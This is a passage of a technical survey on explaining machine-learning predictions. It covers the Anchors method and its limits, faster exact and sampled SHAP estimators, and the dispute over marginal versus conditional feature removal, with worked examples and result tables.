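Ribeiro and colleagues found some very short anchors. A program that tags parts of speech labeled "play" a noun if the word before it was a determiner, such as "a". A system that answers questions about pictures answered "dog" for one photograph, and the anchor was the word "What" in the question. The system even answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture showed.

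Another model predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again. The anchor for one man was that he was male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had committed a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. The rule is good reason for suspicion, but the search only adds conditions, so a rule can contain one that later additions made unnecessary. Changing only the man's race and querying the model again would be a more direct test.

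### Simulated users

In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors against LIME on three tabular datasets: census data on incomes, the prison records, and loans from Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each. A simulated user then used one explanation to predict the model's output for new cases.

The user with an anchor answered only when the anchor's conditions held, and was right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average. The user with a LIME explanation applied its weights to every case and was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. The comparison favors anchors because only the anchor user could skip hard cases.

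Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who applied LIME only when the surrogate's probability passed a threshold. They tuned the threshold until this user was as precise as the one with anchors, and then compared coverage. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of cases covered by an anchor and the second is the percentage covered by LIME:

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
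|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10.7 / 21.6 | 9.7 / 20.2 | 7.6 / 17.3 |
| Prison records | 6.8 / 17.3 | 4.8 / 2.6 | 1.1 / 1.5 |
| Loans | 28.6 / 12.2 | 28.4 / 9.1 | 16.6 / 5.4 |

LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine cases. This time the comparison favours LIME, because the tuning used the test data. The right threshold also varied from 67% to 91%, and a real user would have no way of finding it.

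A single anchor covers little in most of these cases, so a reader needs several to understand a model. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted SP-LIME's greedy selection to pick anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. For the boosted trees on the prison records, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the cases. In the workshop paper, two anchors had covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a set of hospital records, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that those models behaved simply over much of the input space, which suits rules.

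### Twenty-six students

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student looked through ten predictions without explanations, then tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases. They predicted ten new cases again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. They were told to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each student used LIME on either the income data or the prison records, and anchors on the other. The students also predicted a system's answers to questions about two pictures, before and after seeing one explanation.

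| Task, number of explanations | Precision, LIME / anchors | Share answered, LIME / anchors | Seconds per answer, LIME / anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, one | 68.3% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 43.1% | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Incomes, two | 89.9% / 87.4% | 78.5% / 62.3% | 37.8 / 10.5 |
| Prison records, one | 98.1% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 24.6% | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Prison records, two | 72.9% / 95.8% | 63.1% / 45.4% | 24.4 / 19.2 |
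| First picture, one | 57.5% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 31.9% | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second picture, one | 76.3% / 98.9% | 54.2% / 27.3% | 11.1 / 3.7 |

The students were faster with anchors in every row and much more precise in four of the six. In the other two, LIME did as well or slightly better. Students sometimes did worse with LIME than with no explanation. On the first picture, they were right 57.5% of the time with LIME and 61.5% without it. On the prison records, their precision fell from 83.1% with no explanation to 72.9% after two LIME explanations.

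But the students with anchors answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by the share of questions answered gives a rough estimate of the share of all questions answered correctly, which was higher with LIME in every row. After one explanation on the income data, students with LIME answered about 61% of the questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, while students with anchors answered about 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Anchors made the students more cautious, which is more useful when a confident mistake would do serious harm than when any informed guess would help.

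The samples are small. If half the students used each method on a given table, 13 people answered 130 questions with each method, and the 97.8% for anchors on the prison records is based on about 32 answers. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. Two students expected to be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

### Long rules, empty rules and conflicts

An anchor can become too specific to be useful when the prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married blue-collar worker whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine of his twelve features, including his country, race and age range. A reader can learn from it that almost any change could reverse the prediction, but little else about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be the better choice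 in such cases, although readers may still apply its weights too widely.

The opposite can happen when one class is very common. Suppose a fraud detector passes 99% of payments. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.99 for any payment that passes, so the explanation is blank. The Alibi documentation describes such blank anchors, with a coverage of 1, as typical of very imbalanced data.

Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because each anchor has high precision, and suggested raising τ if it happened. As printed, the two Lending Club anchors in their own paper both apply to someone with a FICO score of exactly 649 who wants to borrow $6,000, but one predicts a bad loan and the other a good one. This overlap is probably just due to how they wrote the ends of the ranges. However, in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based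 Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) used formal logic and found such conflicts in all twelve combinations of model and data that they tried.

The altered images are a further weakness. In the workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues argued that laying the kept patches over another photograph gives more robust explanations than greying out the rest. One anchor for "zebra" showed that the model needed neither four legs nor a head to make that prediction. But a precision of 0.95 on such unrealistic copies may not hold for the pictures the model is used on. *GANchors* (2019) tries to fix this by making the copies with generative models, which learn to produce realistic images.

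### What Anchors does with text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that Ribeiro's released code handles text differently from the 2018 paper. By default it replaces words with the token "UNK" instead of similar words, so the copies are not coherent sentences. Each word outside the rule has a 1/2 chance of being replaced. The code also looks for the shortest rule, as in the workshop version, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

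Lopardo and colleagues then worked out which words Anchors should choose. To make the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the search examines every rule and that the model's only input is a text's word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

Repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" m times. The rule "good" fails only if every "very" is deleted from the perturbed copy, which happens with probability 1/2ᵐ. With four occurrences of "very", the rule's precision is 1 − 1/16 = 0.94, so the anchor needs both words. With five, it is 1 − 1/32 = 0.97, and "good" is enough on its own, even though the model still requires both words. The released code behaved as predicted in most of 100 runs. LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all occurrences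 of a word together.

For linear models, the theory predicts that Anchors will choose only words that favour the prediction, starting with those that have the largest coefficient after weighting for rarity. Lopardo and colleagues tested this with logistic regressions on three sets of reviews, measuring the overlap between the anchor and the predicted list (the number of words in both, divided by the number in either). The average overlap was 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32, but for predictions with less than 75% confidence it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When a model is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold and the code picks among them more or less at random. A word's presence in the anchor is then weak evidence of how much the word matters compared with others.

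Lopardo and colleagues found similar results for neural networks when they replaced the coefficients with the network's gradient. The overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three networks and the same three data sets, and was again higher for less confident predictions. Someone with access to the network's internals could therefore get many of the same words from a gradient, with far fewer queries.

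### How much an anchor rules out

Günther and colleagues developed a theory, for tabular data, of when an explanation lets a user rule out any pattern of predictions on other inputs. An anchor with a precision below 1 rules out nothing if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. A deep enough tree can give any labels to any finite list of other inputs, by putting each in its own tiny region, while the anchor keeps its stated precision. An anchor does rule something out if its precision is exactly 1 or if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

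Sampling can't establish a precision of exactly 1, so for complex models the result covers most anchors that people compute. These anchors are still informative, since a precision of 0.97 means that the prediction stays the same for 97% of the copies that satisfy the rule. But the user can't be sure about any particular one, such as the applicant in front of her.

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, object to averaging over the points a rule covers. The rule "income over $40,000" could hold for 95% of the applicants it covers and still fail for most of those who earn between $40,000 and $41,000. Their Sufficient Rules require the prediction to be stable at every point the rule covers. The method also works for models that predict a number, without cutting numerical features into ranges beforehand.

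On three data sets, Amoukou and Brunel's Sufficient Rules held for 95% to 97% of the unseen cases they covered, and anchors held for 92% to 96%. The two methods differed more in the length of their rules. On a set of health records, about 70% of the anchors had a single condition, but the longest had 16, compared with 7 for the longest Sufficient Rule. The comparison may have favored Sufficient Rules, because it covered only explanations of random forests and the method uses a random forest to estimate its probabilities.

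### Reusing old rules

Anchors needs so many queries that it is hard to use on large language models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds to explain how Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, judged one film review. Their method saves time by storing an unfinished rule, with a precision of about 0.8, from each search. When a similar input arrives, the method replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text, so that "best" might become "nice". The usual search then continues from the adapted rule until its precision reaches 0.95.

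This cut the average time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. The explanations became slightly worse. The average rule grew from 4.3 words to 5.4 and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, because some borrowed words didn't suit the new text and the search had to add others. For faster models, such as random forests and small neural networks, Yu and colleagues report that the method roughly halved the time.

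## Computing SHAP values faster, from 2018

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all 2^M subsets of its M features. With 30 features, that means about 1.07 billion subsets, so a single explanation would take about twelve days at a thousand evaluations per second. Kernel SHAP avoids most of this work by sampling the subsets, but its estimates vary from run to run. Since 2018, researchers have found faster exact methods for some types of model and better ways of sampling for the rest.

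### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data, such as those trained with the popular software package XGBoost, add up the outputs of decision trees. XGBoost trains the trees one after another. A feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so a fast method for one tree is enough. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) announced such a method, and Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described it in full in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They called it Tree SHAP, now usually written TreeSHAP.

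The main alternative was a method Ando Saabas described on a blog in 2014. It follows the input down the tree and, at each split, credits the feature used with the change in the average output. Lundberg and colleagues showed a flaw in this method using two small trees that score a patient's risk. Each tree has four leaves, with a quarter of the patients in each leaf. The first tree splits on fever first, and outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the average output rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

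The other tree adds 10 for any patient with a cough, and splits on cough first. The average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough affects the output more in this tree than in the first, yet its credit falls from 40 to 25. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

Computing SHAP values for a tree requires its average output when only some features are known. At a split on a known feature, TreeSHAP follows the branch the input takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Doing this separately for every subset of features would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP handles all the subsets together as it moves down the tree.

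Suppose the loan model's tree splits on steady income, then savings, then a guarantor, and that each feature is independently present in half of the training rows. Only two leaves lead to approval. One requires income and savings, and the other requires income, no savings and a guarantor. The remaining leaves output 0 and contribute nothing.

Take the savings feature at the leaf for applicants without savings. If savings are hidden, half of the flow goes towards this leaf, and if they are known, none does, because this applicant has savings. The change is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. It has to be multiplied by the flow that the other two features let through:

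- with income and guarantor both hidden, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4;
- with exactly one of them known, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, adding the two cases;
- with both known, 1.

Shapley's formula gives these three sizes of subset the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the total is 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 7/12. The contribution of savings at this leaf is therefore −1/2 × 7/12 = −7/24. The same calculation for the other features and the other leaf gives:

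| Leaf | Steady income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Income, no savings, guarantor | 1/12 | −7/24 | 1/12 |
| Sum | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

These values match the ones Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rule gave for the same applicant, and together with the base value of 3/8 they add up to 1.

The calculation needs only one total for each size of subset. TreeSHAP updates these totals at every split on the way down the tree. For a path with ten different features, it stores eleven totals, where the slow method would go through 1,024 subsets. At the leaf, it removes the features from the totals one at a time to find what each contributed. For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D, the running time grows in proportion to TLD² instead of TL2^M. Explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10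 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce explanations with little noise for kidney patients' records, which had 333 features. They also wanted interaction values, which separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. In the first fever tree, the joint effect is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so each symptom's SHAP value of 30 consists of its own effect of 20 plus 10, half of the joint effect. Estimating all the interaction values for the kidney data by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time.

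### From single predictions to the whole model

Once explanations can be computed this quickly, one can explain every row of a data set and plot the results together. A SHAP summary plot has a line for each feature, with the most important features at the top. Each person has one dot on every line. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that person, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values.

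Lundberg and colleagues drew a SHAP summary plot for a model of mortality, using 79 features of 14,407 Americans who had been examined in the early 1970s and followed until 1992. Many medical measurements had long tails to the right, so they mattered little for most people but raised the predicted risk a lot for a few. A bar chart of average importance would rank such a feature low and hide its large effect on those few people. There were no similar tails to the left, meaning that no test result lowered the predicted risk as much as an abnormal one could raise it.

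Another plot shows each person's blood pressure against its SHAP value. A systolic reading of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. This is a pattern in the model's predictions, and doctors would need other evidence to conclude that high blood pressure is more dangerous in the young.

SHAP values can also divide up a model's error instead of its output. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, trained on one year of data and run on the next three. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap wasn't noticeable in the model's overall error, but the share of the error due to the room feature jumped. Plots of each feature's share also revealed a real problem that nobody had noticed, a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that affected the general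 anaesthesia feature. The model had 2,185 features, though, so a hospital would need an automatic way to choose which plots to look at.

### Where exact answers are possible

Exact SHAP values are unusually easy to compute for trees. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. The average is easy to work out from the SHAP values, because they add up to the prediction minus the average. To get the SHAP values from averages, they computed the model's average output under several altered feature distributions and solved a set of linear equations.

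The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, so their SHAP values are too. For neural networks with sigmoid units, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient method for #P-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is #P-hard even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, because of the curve that turns the model's score into a probability. The score is linear, so a user can explain the log odds instead with the Linear SHAP formula.

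Real features are rarely independent, and SHAP's original definition averages over the hidden features given the known ones. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that if the training data serve as the distribution, computing these SHAP values is #P-hard, even for a model that outputs one of its features. TreeSHAP runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve this problem in general unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time. Its answers are exact for the averages it gets by walking down the tree, which can differ from the true conditional averages when features are correlated.

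Replacing hidden features regardless of the known ones (marginal removal) is often easier than respecting the relationship between them (conditional removal). Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared the two. The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time method is likely to exist:

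| Model | Marginal removal, training data | Conditional removal, independent features | Conditional removal, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of regression trees | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Forests that decide by majority vote | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |

Exact SHAP values are therefore quick to compute for a forest that adds up its trees' scores, but not for one that counts their votes.

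SHAP values can also be hard to approximate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied rules that accept an input if at least one of several combinations of features is present. The loan rule has this form, since it approves anyone with income and savings, or income and a guarantor. It is easy to explain because it has only three features. But the researchers proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a small relative error for large rules of this kind, even when each combination has only two features. An efficient method also can't always tell which of two features has the higher SHAP value.

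This is consistent with the accuracy guarantee for Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, because that guarantee concerns absolute error. It is feasible to get within 0.01 of a value, but not within 1% of a value that may be as small as one billionth. An absolute error of 0.01 is good enough for most users, though the ranking of features with nearly equal values remains unreliable.

Hardness results also describe the worst case, and particular models can be easier. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for tensor networks, which are more expressive than trees, and identifies width as a central obstacle for neural networks with binary weights. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values for neural networks on data sets where this had been infeasible. These values can be used to check estimators on neural networks. Most earlier tests on models with many features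 had to use trees, because the exact values were known only for them. TreeMSR, an estimator built on trees, was erratic on neural networks.

### Getting more from each query

For models with no fast exact method, the usual approach is still to sample masks and fit a regression, as Kernel SHAP does. The simplest improvement is paired sampling, which uses each mask together with its complement. If the software queries the loan model with only income and savings, it also queries the model with only the guarantor.

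Researchers knew for years that pairing helped. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained why it does. Any value function v can be split into an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2,

where Sᶜ is the complement of S. Only the odd part affects the Shapley value. To see this, take any order of the features and reverse it. A feature that joined the set S now joins the complement of S together with itself, and for an even function, whatever it added the first time it now takes away. The two cancel in the average over all orders. Pairing separates the two parts, so the regression doesn't waste effort on the irrelevant one. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows a related benefit. Paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a larger regression that also includes a term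 for every pair of features.

Whole orders can be paired as well as masks. In a ten-feature example in *Shapley Values* (2025), paired orders gave steadier estimates than paired masks for the same number of samples. But each pair of orders takes 20 queries and each pair of masks only two, so Kernel SHAP was the better choice when queries were the main constraint.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed which masks the regression uses. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large masks most often. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random mask of that size. The rule comes from leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the fit. The table gives the average squared error relative to the size of the true values, with ten queries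 per feature:

| Data | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On average, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the SHAP package, which already pairs its masks and avoids repeating them. Those two older techniques account for most of the improvement over the basic version on three of these four data sets. When Musco and Witter tested pairing separately, it reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more. The error is squared, so a value of 0.014 corresponds to a discrepancy of about 12%.

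Leverage SHAP is also guaranteed to fit the regression nearly as well as if it had used every mask, given a number of queries proportional to n log n for n features. The error in the SHAP values also depends on how far the model is from additive, so a model with strong interactions needs more queries. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes of order n log² n for Leverage SHAP and n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP, under its own accuracy criterion. These are upper limits on the samples needed, so the real gap may be smaller, but *Verified SHAP* also found Leverage SHAP more accurate on neural networks.

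The strongest recent estimators model interactions too. OddSHAP first fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs to find which groups of features interact, then runs a regression with only odd terms. Fumagalli and colleagues, who developed it, compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with about 100 queries per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by RegressionMSR at 2.6 and Leverage SHAP at 3.25. It had the lowest error on all four problems with 60 or more features, but other methods did better on the four smaller ones. On a problem with 30 features, it needed 2,281 queries instead of a billion, and its mean squared error was about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's.

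All of these methods fix their rule for choosing masks before getting any outputs. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses the outputs so far to pick the mask that should most reduce uncertainty about the SHAP values. This takes fewer queries, but working out the best next mask can take hours or days, and the experiments stopped at 512 queries. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) applied the odd-part idea to the same approach and cut this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, their method beats the others for the same total time when a query takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are enough. For a faster model, extra random masks are a better use of the time.

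Someone who has to explain millions of predictions can also train a model to produce the explanations. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, trains a neural network to output all the SHAP values for an input in one step by minimizing Kernel SHAP's regression error. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later explanation takes very little. However, the network is a second black box, and its errors may be large on unusual inputs. Musco and Witter regard this as a separate problem from theirs, because FastSHAP shares information between predictions while Leverage SHAP explains each one from scratch.

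### Masking the prompt of a language model

The same methods apply to large language models if the parts are words, sentences or retrieved passages in the prompt. A mask removes some of them, and the value function computes a number from the model's response, such as the probability the model gives to its original answer. Each mask requires running the model, which may take seconds and, as *ShaplEIG* points out, may cost money if the model is available only through a paid service.

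Prompts also have many parts that matter only in combination. A question may need facts from three different sentences, and removing any one sentence makes the answer wrong. SHAP values would divide the credit among the three sentences without showing that they work together. A document of 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples, so testing every group is infeasible.

*SPEX* (2025) relies on interactions being sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible groups of features have much effect. The loan model is a small example, because its output is AB + AC − ABC, where each letter is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is absent. SPEX searches for a short sum of such group effects that reproduces the model's outputs on sampled masks. In one test on a context of 128 sentences, the most important group of three it found was the three sentences people had marked as relevant.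 As the inputs grew, its running time stayed about the same, while the running time of methods that list every interaction increased very rapidly.

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs per explanation. At half a second each, 20,000 runs take almost three hours. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs by a factor of ten, which would cut this time to about 17 minutes. It relies on the fact that when a large group of prompt parts interacts in a language model, smaller groups within it usually matter as well. Boosted trees are good at finding such patterns because each split builds on the ones above it. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted trees to the model's outputs for masked prompts and extracts the important interactions from the trees. OddSHAP uses the same procedure to choose its terms.

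Across four data sets, ProxySPEX reproduced the language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part of the input a single number. The parts it identified also influenced the output over 20% more than the parts those methods chose. These tests used masked prompts, which often have gaps that no ordinary user would leave, so they don't show how well the explanations would predict the model's response to a naturally reworded question.

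## The dispute over how to remove a feature, from 2019

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal, but Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal. They treated this as a simplifying approximation, though the two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

Suppose an applicant has a high income and her savings are hidden. Conditional removal averages the model's output over the savings of people with similar incomes, and marginal removal averages it over the savings of everyone in the background data. If S is the set of known features and H the set of hidden ones, the two value functions are

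conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S],

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H)].

The two are different quantities, so drawing more samples won't make them equal. From 2019, several groups argued about which one an explanation should use.

### A feature that copies another

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum show the difference with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model's average output is 1/2, and its output for the input (1, 1) is 1, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two features.

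| Known features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, x₁ adds 1/2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0. Under conditional removal, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/4.

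The marginal answer correctly describes the program, which never reads x₂, while the conditional answer correctly describes what the features reveal about the output, since x₂ alone is enough to predict it perfectly. Conditional removal also gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on every input that occurs. A model that outputs x₂, or the average of x₁ and x₂, agrees with the original on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and conditional removal gives each feature 1/4 for all three. Under marginal removal, x₂ gets none, all or half of the credit, depending on which of these models the developer trained.

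Shapley's dummy axiom gives zero credit to a player who never adds anything. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model. In the table, x₂ raises the conditional value from 1/2 to 1, so it isn't a dummy and can receive credit without breaching the axiom, even though the model ignores it.

### The case for modelling dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the 2017 definition as the target. If SHAP should measure the conditional average, and real features are rarely independent, Kernel SHAP's explanations may be very wrong, even for a linear model. The three researchers, who worked at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo, kept Kernel SHAP's regression and changed only how it fills in the hidden features. They tried four ways:

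1. Assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a formula for the hidden features given the known ones.
2. Use the normal distribution only for the dependence between features, and keep each feature's own distribution (a Gaussian copula).
3. Reuse the training rows, giving more weight to rows whose known features are close to the applicant's.
4. Reuse the training rows when at most three features are known, and use one of the two formulas otherwise, because few rows match on many features at once.

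Simulated data let them calculate the conditional SHAP values and measure each method's average error. These are the results for boosted trees trained on ten features with skewed distributions:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Weighted training rows | 0.307 |
| Weighted training rows with normal distribution | 0.199 |

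The new methods clearly estimate conditional SHAP values better. But the experiment used those values as its standard of comparison, so it can't show that they are the right thing to estimate.

The choice can matter a lot in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted probability most according to their method was the one that lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP.

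Their work became the R package shapr, which Python users can now call. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the more popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, and shapr can be slower because it accounts for dependence between features.

### Credit for features the model ignores

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), written at Google, compared the ways researchers had turned a model into a cooperative game. These give very different results, and Sundararajan and Najmi thought this made it meaningless to call the Shapley value the unique solution. They were especially critical of conditional removal.

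In their diabetes example, a linear model uses three of ten features to predict how the disease will progress over a year, but conditional removal also gave credit to the other seven. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses gender could see gender given credit for a prediction and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Conditional removal can also make a helpful feature look harmful. Suppose a model outputs 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common inputs (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. But y gets an attribution of about +16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y gets credit for indicating the value of x, which has a much larger effect on the output.

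Estimating the conditional average is hard too. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, knowing her income singles out her row. If her values for the other features are also unique, whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole difference from the average, so all the features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. One can average over similar rows instead of identical ones, as Aas and colleagues do. But Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with how similar the rows had to be, and saw no clear way to choose the degree of similarity.

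They proposed Baseline Shapley, which replaces each hidden feature with its value in one chosen input, the baseline. A feature the model ignores then always gets zero. Averaging the results over many baselines drawn from the data gives marginal removal.

### Setting an input or observing it

Janzing and colleagues, at Amazon Research in Tübingen, reached a similar conclusion through the theory of causality. In that field, Judea Pearl distinguished observing a value from setting it. If we observe that x₂ is 1 in the copied-feature example, we learn that x₁ is 1 too, but we learn nothing about x₁ by typing a 1 into the program's second input.

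Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should say how the program's inputs affect its output. Setting some inputs doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the resulting average output is exactly the marginal value. On this view, Kernel SHAP's approximation was right, the definition it approximated was wrong, and the change by which Aas and colleagues "improved" SHAP was a mistake. In a footnote, they add that the tree method in the SHAP package had by then switched to marginal removal.

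The argument is sound if the aim is to explain the program, but their experiments add little to it. They compared both kinds of SHAP value with the Linear SHAP formula, which already assumes marginal removal, and found smaller errors with marginal removal. Aas and colleagues had measured errors against conditional values, so each team's preferred method did better under that team's own definition of the correct values.

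### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee returned to the question in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), written with Chen and Janizek. They argue that marginal removal suits someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional removal suits someone who wants to learn about the world from the data.

Their first example is a model of loan defaults trained on Lending Club data. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. Resetting features in the order given by marginal SHAP values lowered the predicted risk much more than using conditional values. This was guaranteed because the model was linear in the log odds, so a marginal SHAP value was exactly the change from resetting that feature. Conditional values sometimes led to resetting features that the model barely used.

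The second example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP values spread the credit over the group and identified more of the 40 genes.

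But the elastic net, a different regression, spreads its weights over correlated genes by itself. It did about as well with marginal SHAP values, and fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than to switch to conditional values.

Conditional credit for an unused feature can also be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Conditional removal still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with the features the model uses. Conditional removal could similarly reveal that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for gender. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could also find stand-ins by checking the correlations directly.

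### Redundant copies and impossible inputs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice as a catch-22, because both kinds of removal have serious faults.

Under conditional removal, the attributions depend on which features the explanation includes. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants with both steady income and savings, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have steady income and half have savings, independently of each other. For an applicant with both, the output is 1 and the average is 1/4, so each feature gets 3/8. If the explanation also includes a second record of her savings, which the model ignores, conditional removal gives 5/12 to her income and 1/6 to each savings record. The total for savings falls from 3/8 to 1/3, although the model and the applicant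 are the same. Marginal removal would give the extra record zero and leave the other attributions unchanged.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) propose to avoid this problem by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second record is known to be a copy of the first, it always comes later, so it adds nothing and gets a value of zero. This requires causal knowledge that the data alone may not provide. Kumar and colleagues see the explanation's dependence on how much the user knows as a significant weakness.

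Marginal removal has the opposite fault, since it queries the model on inputs that can't exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two are known and the third is drawn at random, it will almost never equal their product. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation.

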